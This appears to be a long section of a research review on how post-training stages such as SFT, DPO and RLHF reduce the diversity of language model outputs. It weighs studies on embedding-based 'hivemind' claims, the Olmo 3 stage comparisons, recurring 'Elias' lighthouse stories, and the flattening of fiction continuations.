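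One way around the problem is to use tasks with a known set of valid answers. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, did this in some of their tests of 14 language models. They define diversity as the effective number of valid answers a model gives, calculated from entropy, divided by the number that exist. If there are four valid answers and a model's valid output is split between them 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the effective number is about 1.2 and the diversity is 1.2/4, or about 0.3. Invalid answers don't count, so a model can't raise its diversity score by making mistakes.

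They found that the models put most of their probability on a few valid continuations. Many other valid ones had very low probabilities and were mixed in with invalid ones, so raising the sampling temperature brought back nonsense along with the missing variety. For example, GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. Any real city is a correct answer, so the missing cities can't have been errors.

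The city example is a strong reply to the claim that the missing variety was all bad output, but it shows only how a finished model behaves, not which stage of training caused that behavior. Karouzos and colleagues' work on Olmo 3 addresses that more directly, because it separates discarded errors from genuine narrowing.

### Two metaphors for time, or one

Much of the public alarm comes from Jiang and colleagues' comparison of models from different companies. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. They converted the 1,250 answers into embeddings and plotted them in two dimensions. Two clusters stood out, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

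The pattern went beyond metaphors. For 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, where the maximum is 1. Answers from different models were also alike, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Two versions of Qwen, asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Jiang and colleagues called the effect an artificial hivemind and warned that it could make human thought more uniform.

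In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models and also obtained answers from 43 of the original models. The two-dimensional picture was misleading because two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new answers, depending on the topic and the embedding model. So they had another language model, Claude Fable 5, read every answer and record what each one compared time to.

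| What time is compared to | Original models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| A weaver or weaving | 3.3% | 13.6% |

Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The original models' answers included the river and many rarer comparisons, but no sizeable second cluster. This corrects the description but makes the answers look more concentrated. Among the newer models' answers that used only one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86. Time was also an unusually favourable example for Jiang and colleagues, since it was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

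Schaeffer and colleagues' more important criticism concerns the baseline for the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, whose similarity is only about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to one question will score higher because they share a subject and a language. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Convergence therefore remains after the correction, but it is much smaller than the original comparison implied. Jiang and colleagues have since acknowledged, in a revised version of their paper, that unrelated prompts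 are not a matched baseline.

Nobody knows how varied people's answers would be. "Time is a river" goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a crowd of people might choose it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts but discarded what they received because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

They also found that users could reduce the concentration by changing the prompt. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers they could classify. The share fell to about 35% when the prompt described the model as a poet who avoids clichés, or told it to avoid what most models would write. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

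Neither study measured the effect of preference tuning. Jiang and colleagues tested finished models and left the comparison with base models to future work. Models might all compare time to a river because companies tune them in similar ways, because they learned from similar text, or because people have made that comparison for thousands of years.

### Alike in meaning, different in manner

A single similarity score also doesn't show what kind of similarity it measures. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, replaced it with 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. They had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair, to see how well the measures matched readers' impressions. The raters judged similarity of meaning separately from similarity of form.

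Embedding similarity correlated only moderately with raters' scores for similarity of meaning (0.42). Matching the two answers sentence by sentence gave a higher correlation, 0.61. The correlation between embedding similarity and the scores for form was 0.14, which could easily be chance. People who rated form seemed to notice lists and length, which embeddings mostly did not capture. In one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85, the raters gave 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

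Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 recent models on 279 open-ended prompts, with at least 30 answers from each model per prompt. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers from the same model, between answers to the same prompt from different models, and between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. The last column below shows how much of the gap between "same model" and "random pair" comes from changing the model alone.

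| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | Share from changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 9% |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 20% |
| Exact wording | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 66% |
| Type of closing | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 90% |

Different companies' models give nearly the same answer when the answers are compared by their embeddings. But the wording differs a good deal, and each model has its own typical ways of beginning and ending an answer.

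Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models, taking one release per family from 2024, 2025 and 2026. The variety within each model's own answers changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures, falling on 17 of them. The differences between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14. For instance, individual models became more consistent in how common their words were, while the gap between models on this measure widened by about a third. The models moved 10% closer together when compared using embeddings, but about 10% further apart when compared by sentence-by-sentence matching.

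These findings weaken the claim that all models are merging into one. They don't show that range is being preserved, because a model whose own outputs grow more alike is still narrowing. Someone who uses only one assistant sees more repetition each year and doesn't benefit from how other assistants differ. An editor who receives stories written with five different models might benefit, but only if the models differ in something the editor cares about. The models diverged most in type of closing, type of opening and richness of vocabulary. None of the 25 measures covers plot, point of view or what a story leaves unsaid.

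Because embedding scores agree only weakly with readers' judgments, they can suggest convergence where readers see differences, as in the pair with a score of 0.85, but they could also fail to detect a loss that readers would notice. The models differed in size and design from year to year, and the team chose mostly small ones because it needed so many answers from each, so the trend over time can't be attributed to preference tuning.

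### How varied a model ought to be

Calling a model's output "too uniform" implies a standard, and some tasks have one. A model that simulates survey respondents should vary as much as the respondents do. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families against this standard. They divided each model's collision probability (the chance that two randomly drawn answers match) by the collision probability for people.

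Suppose people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three options. Two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a model asked the same question splits 80%, 15% and 5%, two of its answers agree with probability 0.665. That is 1.75 times the rate for people, so the model's answers vary too little.

Skobelev and colleagues used questions from two American surveys and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Each prompt described a demographic group by features such as age, sex, region and education, and asked for one answer from a list. For three of the four models, the median ratio of human to model variety was between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey, so the models' answers had between a third and two thirds of the variety of people's answers. These three models' answers were most uniform on the World Values Survey. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B,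 started close to the human level.

On programming problems, the tuned models were sometimes too varied and sometimes too uniform. The team compared the structure of the models' programs with that of correct solutions written by people. The two Gemma models were again too uniform, but the two Qwen models varied more than people did, and the median ratios of model to human variety ran from 0.74 to 1.64. The first sceptical argument may explain part of the excess, though. The human programs had all passed as correct, while the models' programs only had to be readable as code, so some of the extra variety may come from wrong solutions.

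More training on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. A small amount of training could move a model further from the human level. Early in its training on one of the American surveys, Qwen3.5-2B went from close to the human level to a ratio of 2.22 before it recovered.

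Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be:

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

C is the collision probability, and the KL divergence measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than a perfect model would. If the divergence is 0.01, the model's collision probability can differ from people's by at most 0.1. In the example, people's collision probability is 0.38, so the model's must lie between 0.28 and 0.48. A model that predicts people's answers well enough can't collapse onto one of them.

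This counters the view that language models must be uniform. It is less reassuring about preference tuning, which aims for the answers people rate most highly rather than the full spread of answers they would give. A model can achieve that aim and still be far from the human distribution, in which case the bound may allow a large gap. The ratio also doesn't reflect which answers a model favors. If the model in the example split 20%, 30% and 50%, reversing people's order of preference, its ratio would be exactly 1.

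Survey answers are a poor guide to literature. A survey has a short list of options and a known population, and it is meant to reproduce the actual split. Few readers want a model's stories to match the proportions of what people write, since that would include a great many ordinary stories, and a fiction editor might reasonably want more variety than a typical pile of submissions contains. A human baseline for the ladder scene could be either sixteen attempts by one writer or one attempt each by sixteen writers. The single writer's attempts would probably share a voice and some favourite subjects, so a model that looked too uniform beside the sixteen writers might look quite varied beside the one.

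## Which training stage narrows outputs, and how much of the loss was error

Before preference tuning begins, a model has usually been trained to imitate many example answers. People who attribute the narrowing to the training objective, the raters or the written criteria assume that preference tuning causes it. If imitation accounts for most of the narrowing, better raters and a different penalty will recover little of the lost range.

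### The 2022 dispute

In November 2022 a researcher writing as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, based on work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. It compared OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, a later version that follows instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

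Janus doubted that tuning had merely acted like a lower sampling temperature, because raising the temperature didn't undo the effect. At 1.4 the answers barely changed. At 1.9 they followed the same template until they broke down into nonsense. Janus also rewrote parts of an answer by hand and let the model continue. Most of these continuations ended with the same conclusion, sometimes word for word.

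The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF", but OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. Janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, and a reader replied with a link to OpenAI's new documentation. OpenAI had used FeedME, which is SFT on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Janus had talked to dozens of people over several months about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and none had questioned the assumption.

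Even after the correction, preference tuning may still be partly responsible. Training a model to imitate only the top-rated outputs still uses human preferences. OpenAI's Jan Leike had told another reader that those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, SFT may have copied patterns that RLHF created. This possibility also complicates later studies, because developers now take much of their SFT data from finished assistants.

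A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model's answers did not concentrate on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. The post suggests that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point, whereas ordinary SFT usually has no such penalty. That argument is weak at the usual values of β, which allow a great deal of narrowing, and the post acknowledges that its mathematical bound may be too loose to matter in practice.

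One reader objected that the follow-up was the wrong test because it measured uncertainty about the next token, which can stay high even when finished texts converge. For example, a model that chooses between two equally likely words at each step could write 2³⁰⁰ different 300-word stories that all end with a wedding. The reader was thinking of an experimental model whose stories all ended at a wedding party. The reader had also spent hours requesting Japanese waka poems, and found that text-davinci-003 wrote only greeting-card verse, while text-davinci-002 readily varied its topics and forms.

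### Early comparisons of the stages

In a controlled comparison the following year, Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on about 120,000 posts and their summaries, then by RLHF with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. The RLHF model's sixteen summaries of any one post varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, though the measure based on contradictions showed no meaningful difference. Across different posts, the RLHF model's summaries were only slightly more alike than the SFT model's.

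In another test, the SFT model wrote sixteen summaries of each post and the reward model picked the best, with no training on its scores. Across posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's ordinary ones. Selecting by reward score was therefore not enough to make summaries of different posts alike, which suggests that training on the scores contributed to the loss of variety. But this selection is also weaker than RLHF, because picking the best of sixteen can make a given summary at most sixteen times more likely, and RLHF has no such limit.

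When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, summaries of the same post became less varied, which contradicts the formula for the ideal solution. The summaries also got worse, as expected. *SuperHF* and the work on curiosity-driven RLHF found that a stronger penalty increased variety.

On general instructions, initial experiments showed no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF models. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures are at fault, since these work best on outputs of about a sentence and RLHF models write longer answers. Another possible explanation is the training data. The summarisation model was fine-tuned on summaries by many Reddit users, but the instruction model was fine-tuned on outputs from text-davinci-003, which had already been through RLHF. If those outputs made the instruction model less varied, a second round of RLHF had less variety to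 remove.

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, looked at whether the narrowing spreads to people who write with a model's help. They hired 38 writers to produce 300 short opinion essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics, one alone, one with davinci and one with text-davinci-003. With either model, pressing tab brought up five suggested continuations. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested, and the models supplied about a third of the text.

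| | Alone | With davinci | With text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of essays on one topic, by their key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct (one of four thresholds) | 94% | 93% | 88% |

With the tuned model, essays by different people were about 8% more similar than essays people wrote alone. The 3% increase with davinci could have been due to chance. The passages that writers composed themselves were as varied as when they wrote alone, so the similarity came mainly from the model's contributions. However, the experiment compares the beginning and end of OpenAI's whole tuning process, and davinci is the wrong base model for that comparison. A reader of the Conjecture follow-up pointed out that OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer model, code-davinci-002.

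Studies that separated the stages reached different answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) measured variety after each step of a typical pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based tuning had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of finished outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cite this study as finding that the reward step caused the loss of variety in creative tasks.

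In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang and colleagues (2025) attribute the narrowing on reasoning problems to SFT. During SFT, a model solved more problems on its first attempt, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts fell rapidly. Later reinforcement learning did not restore that chance. The two studies used different tasks and different training data, and the data may matter more than the training stage.

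### Three routes from one base model

Olmo 3's developers publish both the training data and a copy of the model after each stage, so researchers can examine more closely which stage narrows outputs. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters and descended from one base model by three training routes.

The Think route produces a model that reasons before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million worked solutions written by other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct route produces a model that answers directly, and its SFT data come from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both routes continue with DPO and then reinforcement learning. The third route, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

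Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, contested questions and stories. They removed any written-out reasoning before measuring how much the answers varied. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
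|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT accounts for the largest loss on both of the longer routes, and DPO adds a substantial loss on one of them. In the Instruct row, SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, rather than from the base model. The Think model had already lost 62 points of variety, and Instruct's SFT restored 24 of them, reducing the loss to 38. Since the same method had opposite effects, the text a model imitates evidently matters a great deal.

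Karouzos and colleagues think the number of sources explains the difference, because two closely related teachers write in similar ways. They acknowledge that retraining a narrowed model may have its own effects. The two datasets also differ in other ways; for example, Instruct's leaves out the reasoning and includes examples of using software tools. Preference tuning could still be the original source of a loss that appears at SFT, because DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are finished assistants and Olmo may have inherited a narrowness that their own tuning created.

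DPO lowered variety by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think having little variety left to lose. That can't be the whole reason, because DPO removed about 37% of Instruct's remaining variety and only about 11% of Think's. They add that when a model is already narrow, the preferred and rejected answers both resemble its usual answer, so DPO has little difference to learn from. This is plausible but untested. The preference data also differed, since Instruct's included extra pairs from longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

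RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models also improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. When a language model compared their stories with the base model's, it preferred each about half the time, so they may have kept their range on stories because training hardly changed them. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model sharply when the model has more variety to lose. On the same mathematics problems, this stage alone reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

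Most of the lost variety was in meaning. The average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, while variety of wording stayed level or rose, with a striking rise for stories. The sampling temperature may explain part of this contrast. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. Base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, which lowers their score for wording. At 1.0 the base model would probably also have varied more in meaning, so the true loss may be larger than the table shows.

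Think lost the most variety on questions where people disagree or are often mistaken. The loss was 78% on PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted one another more often than they implied one another, whereas Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions are real differences of opinion or confusion.

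They also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether reasoning made the answers converge. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the six tasks with checkable answers, and variety did not return, apart from a small increase on stories. The narrowing must therefore be in what the models have learned, and changing the format of their answers will not remove it.

### Discarded errors and lost answers

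To find out how much of the loss was error, Karouzos and colleagues used the six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured the average distance among all sixteen answers, then among only the correct ones. If tuning had removed only errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before.

For example, suppose tuning lowers the distance among all answers from 0.40 to 0.20, and the distance among correct answers from 0.30 to 0.20. The loss is 0.20 for all answers and 0.10 for correct ones, so half of the total loss is narrowing among correct answers and the other half comes from removing errors.

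| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with format rules a program can check) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% |

Based on these figures, the sceptics are mostly right about programming but mostly wrong about IFEval. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that each side is partly right, to a degree that depends on the task.

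The IFEval result is the most relevant to open-ended writing because a format rule leaves the content largely free. But an answer counts as "correct" if it obeys the rule, so a rambling letter passes if the instruction was only to avoid commas. Some of the variety that tuning removed from "correct" answers may therefore have been bad writing. The prompts in IFEval, HumanEval and two of the mathematics sets also overlap noticeably with Olmo's tuning data, although Karouzos and colleagues report similar patterns on tasks without this overlap.

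Other features of the method may make the real narrowing look smaller than it is. The method counts a prompt only if the model answered it correctly at least twice, which the base model does less often. The prompts the base model gets right are probably easier and leave less room for different solutions, so the calculation may underestimate how varied its correct answers could be.

The HumanEval figure also depends on embeddings designed for ordinary prose. Karouzos and colleagues tried a measure of how much programs differ in structure, where 1 means they have nothing in common. Think's correct programs scored 0.53 on HumanEval, while the base model's scored 0.89 on MBPP. The two benchmarks contain different problems, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it casts doubt on the idea that nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was error.

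Variety among correct answers has practical value. On one set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of sixteen answers improved the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15% and the Think model's by 7%. These results don't show how much of the lost variety was error in stories or answers to contested questions, where no program can decide which answers are errors.

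### The same data under different methods

If Karouzos and colleagues are right about the data, training on answers from more models should preserve more range. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this by fine-tuning models on synthetic text from different numbers of sources. More diverse sources reduced the collapse and kept the output more varied. This supports the data explanation more directly than the Olmo comparison does, because the experiment deliberately varied the sources.

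Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, asked whether different training methods narrow a model in the same way when the data favour one side. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as putting personal choice first or putting the group first. They trained models to favour one side, using SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

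All three methods made models take the trained side more and more often, even on topics that Dierking and colleagues had kept out of training and in answers that models wrote in their own words. After only a small fraction of one pass through the data, SFT models chose the trained side on nearly every new question. Weaker KL penalties made RLHF and DPO models worse at taking the other side on request, as expected from the formula.

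That last loss matters to users because they can often get variety by asking for it. Before training, the models could take either side when instructed to. Afterwards, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer regardless of the instruction, and mostly could no longer identify which option expressed the opposing view. When Dierking and colleagues gave the Llama models a little more training on identifying the two views, both abilities rose from near zero to over 90%, though the models still mostly chose the trained side by default.

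The experiment shows that narrowing can happen without preference tuning, but it doesn't show that SFT and preference tuning are equally prone to it. With entirely one-sided data, a model that imitates perfectly and a model that maximises reward both give one answer. With mixed data, the methods should differ. If 60% of example answers favour one side, ideal SFT reproduces the 60/40 split, whereas ideal RLHF on a 60/40 preference produces a 98/2 split at β = 0.1. Dierking and colleagues flipped some preference labels in their RLHF runs, but their SFT runs always used one fixed answer per question. No model went through all three methods.

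### Elias and the lighthouse

Another way to find the source of narrowing is to look in the training data for a habit that models share. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used five plain prompts, such as "Write a story," to collect 20,000 stories from a reasoning version of Olmo and three commercial models, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. The other eight words were the names Mara and Elara and six occupations, including clockmaker and librarian.

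These habits don't come from ordinary fiction. The name Elias appears 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, but 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. It is also rare in the web text used to pretrain Olmo 3. It appears more often in the stories in Olmo's tuning data, at 52.7 times per million, so Hamilton and Mimno checked which tuning stage used those stories.

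| Stage | Stories in the training data | Stories with one of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The later stages have a higher concentration of such stories, and Hamilton and Mimno see this as a sign that small datasets can have disproportionate influence when combined with powerful tuning methods. The algebra makes this plausible. Suppose 3% of the SFT model's stories used one of the 11 words, matching its training data, and preference tuning raised the share to 88%. At β = 0.1, the ideal solution needs a reward lead of only about 0.55 points for such stories, equivalent to raters choosing them 63% of the time.

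However, the tracing is weak evidence that preference data caused the habit. About 70% of the stories with these words are in the SFT data, because that dataset is much larger. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. DPO learns from the difference between the two stories, so if Elias appears just as often in the rejected ones, these pairs don't clearly train the model to favour the name. They could examine only Olmo's data, because the other three companies don't publish theirs. They also did not retrain a model without the lighthouse stories to see whether the habit went away.

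The plain prompts also matter, because most stories in the tuning data answer more specific requests, and many are fan fiction about existing characters. "Write a story" gives no details, so the model's answers could be far more uniform than the training data even if no stage had rewarded stories about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno also suggest that tuning may teach models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. Lighthouse stories might then be common because the models avoid so many alternatives.

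Olmo's developers have published the model after each training stage, so someone could give every version the same five prompts and see when Elias appears. This would take much less compute than retraining. Hamilton and Mimno sampled only a finished version. If the lighthouses were already common after SFT, the preference data could not have introduced them. That would fit Nik Khah and Bahreini's study of models as writers and judges, where nearly all of the increase in predictability came with SFT.

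### An experiment that would separate the causes

Existing evidence shows that preference tuning isn't the only training stage that narrows models. In Olmo 3, more variety disappears during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than during preference tuning, and training on one-sided examples can narrow a model without any preference data. But when SFT data is written by models that have already been preference-tuned, it may carry the effects of that tuning, so some of the variety lost during SFT may be due to earlier preference tuning.

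A reader of *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* proposed the remedy in general terms: train various models by various methods on known data. To settle the question, researchers would start from a single base model and vary the SFT data, the preference data and the method separately. One possible design is:

| What changes | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT answers | Written by many people | Written by an assistant that has had only SFT | Written by the same assistant after RLHF |
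| Preference data | Raters' ordinary choices | The same pairs, with the effect of typicality removed | The same pairs, labelled by coin flips |
| Method | DPO | RLHF with a weak KL penalty | RLHF with a strong KL penalty |

The combinations make 27 models, plus three that stop after SFT. The researchers would need to repeat each run with several random seeds. They would also need to compare the tuned models at similar levels of quality, since a narrower model may just have been trained more effectively. The coin-flip runs don't need this matching because they should not improve quality.

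If SFT passes on the effects of earlier tuning, the model trained on the assistant's post-RLHF answers should have a narrower range of outputs than the one trained on its pre-RLHF answers, before either is trained on preference data. If typicality bias is the main cause, removing its effect from the preference data should preserve much of the range under every method. If the objective causes the narrowing, the weak penalty should narrow outputs more than the strong one, even with the corrected preferences.

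The coin-flip labels test the training process itself. They contain no real preference, so an accurate reward model would score all answers about equally, and the ideal solution would leave the SFT model's range unchanged. Any large narrowing in those runs would have to come from errors in the reward model or from training departing from that solution.

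## Whether the lost variety matters in fiction

Losing variety does no harm when the lost outputs are programs that crash or wrong answers to sums. Sceptics who doubt that the loss matters have a harder case to make about fiction, because few readers want the same story twice and no program can mark a story as an error. But an unusual story can also be bad, so evidence that tuned models write more alike doesn't show that readers have lost stories they would have enjoyed.

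### Four versions of a model finish the same stories

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model finish stories that people had written: the base model and the copies saved after SFT, after DPO, and after a last round of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from Tell Me A Story (a collection that 28 recruited writers produced in workshops), and 100 from StoryStar (a website where anyone can publish). They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its sentences, had each version write the rest five times, and compared the results with the author's ending.

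The paper's first measure is how unevenly a story moves between topics. It is calculated by taking the distance between the embeddings of each sentence and the next, then dividing the standard deviation of those distances by their average. Distances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.3 score 0.17, while four distances of 1.0 score zero, although both sets have the same total. In one of the paper's examples, a human writer cuts from a night in a pub to election day, while the tuned model, continuing from the same point, stays with a single brainstorming session over beer.

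For the second measure, a classifier assigned each sentence one main emotion. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The third measure is how much style varies between continuations, based on embeddings designed to capture style and ignore content. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

| | Authors | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
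| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Shortfall from the authors | – | 8% | 15% | 22% | 22% |
| Conflict sentences | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Style variance (authors = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The final tuned model's steps between topics were slightly longer on average than the human authors', but they varied less in length. Li and colleagues also shuffled the sentences within each continuation, which lowered the human authors' score by 0.023 and the final model's by only 0.005. About four fifths of the gap between their scores therefore comes from how the human authors ordered their sentences.

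The base model's 8% shortfall is an average over long and short continuations, whose results differed greatly. When 60% of the story remained to be written, the base model scored 0.106, almost the same as the human authors' 0.107, and the DPO version scored 0.082. When only a tenth remained, the base model scored lower than every tuned version, probably because a handful of sentences is too few for a stable score. Tuning therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss in continuations long enough to measure it. SFT and DPO each removed a similar amount on *The New Yorker* stories, but the whole fall on the workshop stories came with SFT.

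The evidence that preference tuning reduces variety is clearer for style. Li and colleagues compared the five continuations that each version of the model wrote for one opening. SFT reduced their variance in style to 83% of the base model's, and DPO then reduced it to 37%. The SFT and DPO versions had the same instructions and sampling settings. Simple features such as comma rate and word length varied 27% less in the final version than in the authors' endings, a smaller loss.

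The emotion figures need more care. Sentences of fear and of sadness were slightly more common in the final version than in the authors' endings, so the tuned model still writes about feelings. It mostly writes fewer quarrels and less puzzlement. The classifier labels each sentence separately, and it put only 66% of test sentences in the correct group out of four. In the invented scene where Tom returns a ladder to a widow, it would probably label almost every sentence neutral, although the scene is about a death. A rise in neutral sentences could therefore mean that the prose is dull or that it is restrained.

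### The base model as a poor standard

The base model did not write well, so not every move away from it counts as a loss. Nearly half its sentences expressed conflict, more than twice the human authors' share. In one of the workshop stories, a painter wakes after an uncanny night. The author has him smell bacon frying, while the base model writes, "There was this paralyzing trepidation." On *The New Yorker* stories, its sentences averaged about 41 words, against 16 for the human authors, which suggests that it often rambled or dropped its punctuation. Li and colleagues sampled every version at a temperature of 1.2, and base models tend to lose coherence at high temperatures.

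The sixfold style variance is also fragile. It falls to 2.5 times the authors' level when the calculation treats every continuation as eight sentences long. In a further check on matched stories, the base model's variance was 3.0 times the authors', but it fell to 0.7 times when the tuned models' instructions were added to its prompt as plain text. In the same check on the workshop and StoryStar stories, the base model's style varied no more than people's did.

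Much of the fall from six to a half therefore came from losing writing that was out of control, as the sceptics would expect. A smaller loss remains after these corrections. With similar instructions, the base model had 0.70 of the authors' variance and the DPO version had 0.34, so tuning still cut it by about half.

### Flattening or good editing

An editor also cuts melodrama, smooths erratic jumps and keeps the voice consistent, so tuning may be giving a base model editing that it badly needs. Li and colleagues raise this objection themselves and offer two replies.

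Their first reply is that an editor would stop when the prose reached the level of good human writing, whereas tuning went past it, from too much conflict in the base model to too little in the final version. They add that the final version ended up farther from the human authors than the base model was, but their own figures mostly contradict this. Conflict went from 27 percentage points above the human authors' level to 12 below, and surprise or curiosity went from about 12 above to 8 below. Only the neutral share ended slightly farther away.

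The overshoot is real, and most of it came with preference tuning. After SFT, conflict and surprise or curiosity together made up 37% of sentences, close to the authors' 41%. DPO then cut the total to 22%. But Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three other models, and the reply doesn't hold for those.

| Model | Authors of the same stories | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
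| Qwen2.5-32B | 41% | 68% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 68% | 35% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33% | 55% | 33% |

These are the combined shares of conflict and surprise or curiosity in continuations of *New Yorker* stories. All three tuned models came within about two points of the authors' share, which is roughly what a good editor would aim for. Overshooting on this measure may be peculiar to Olmo's training.

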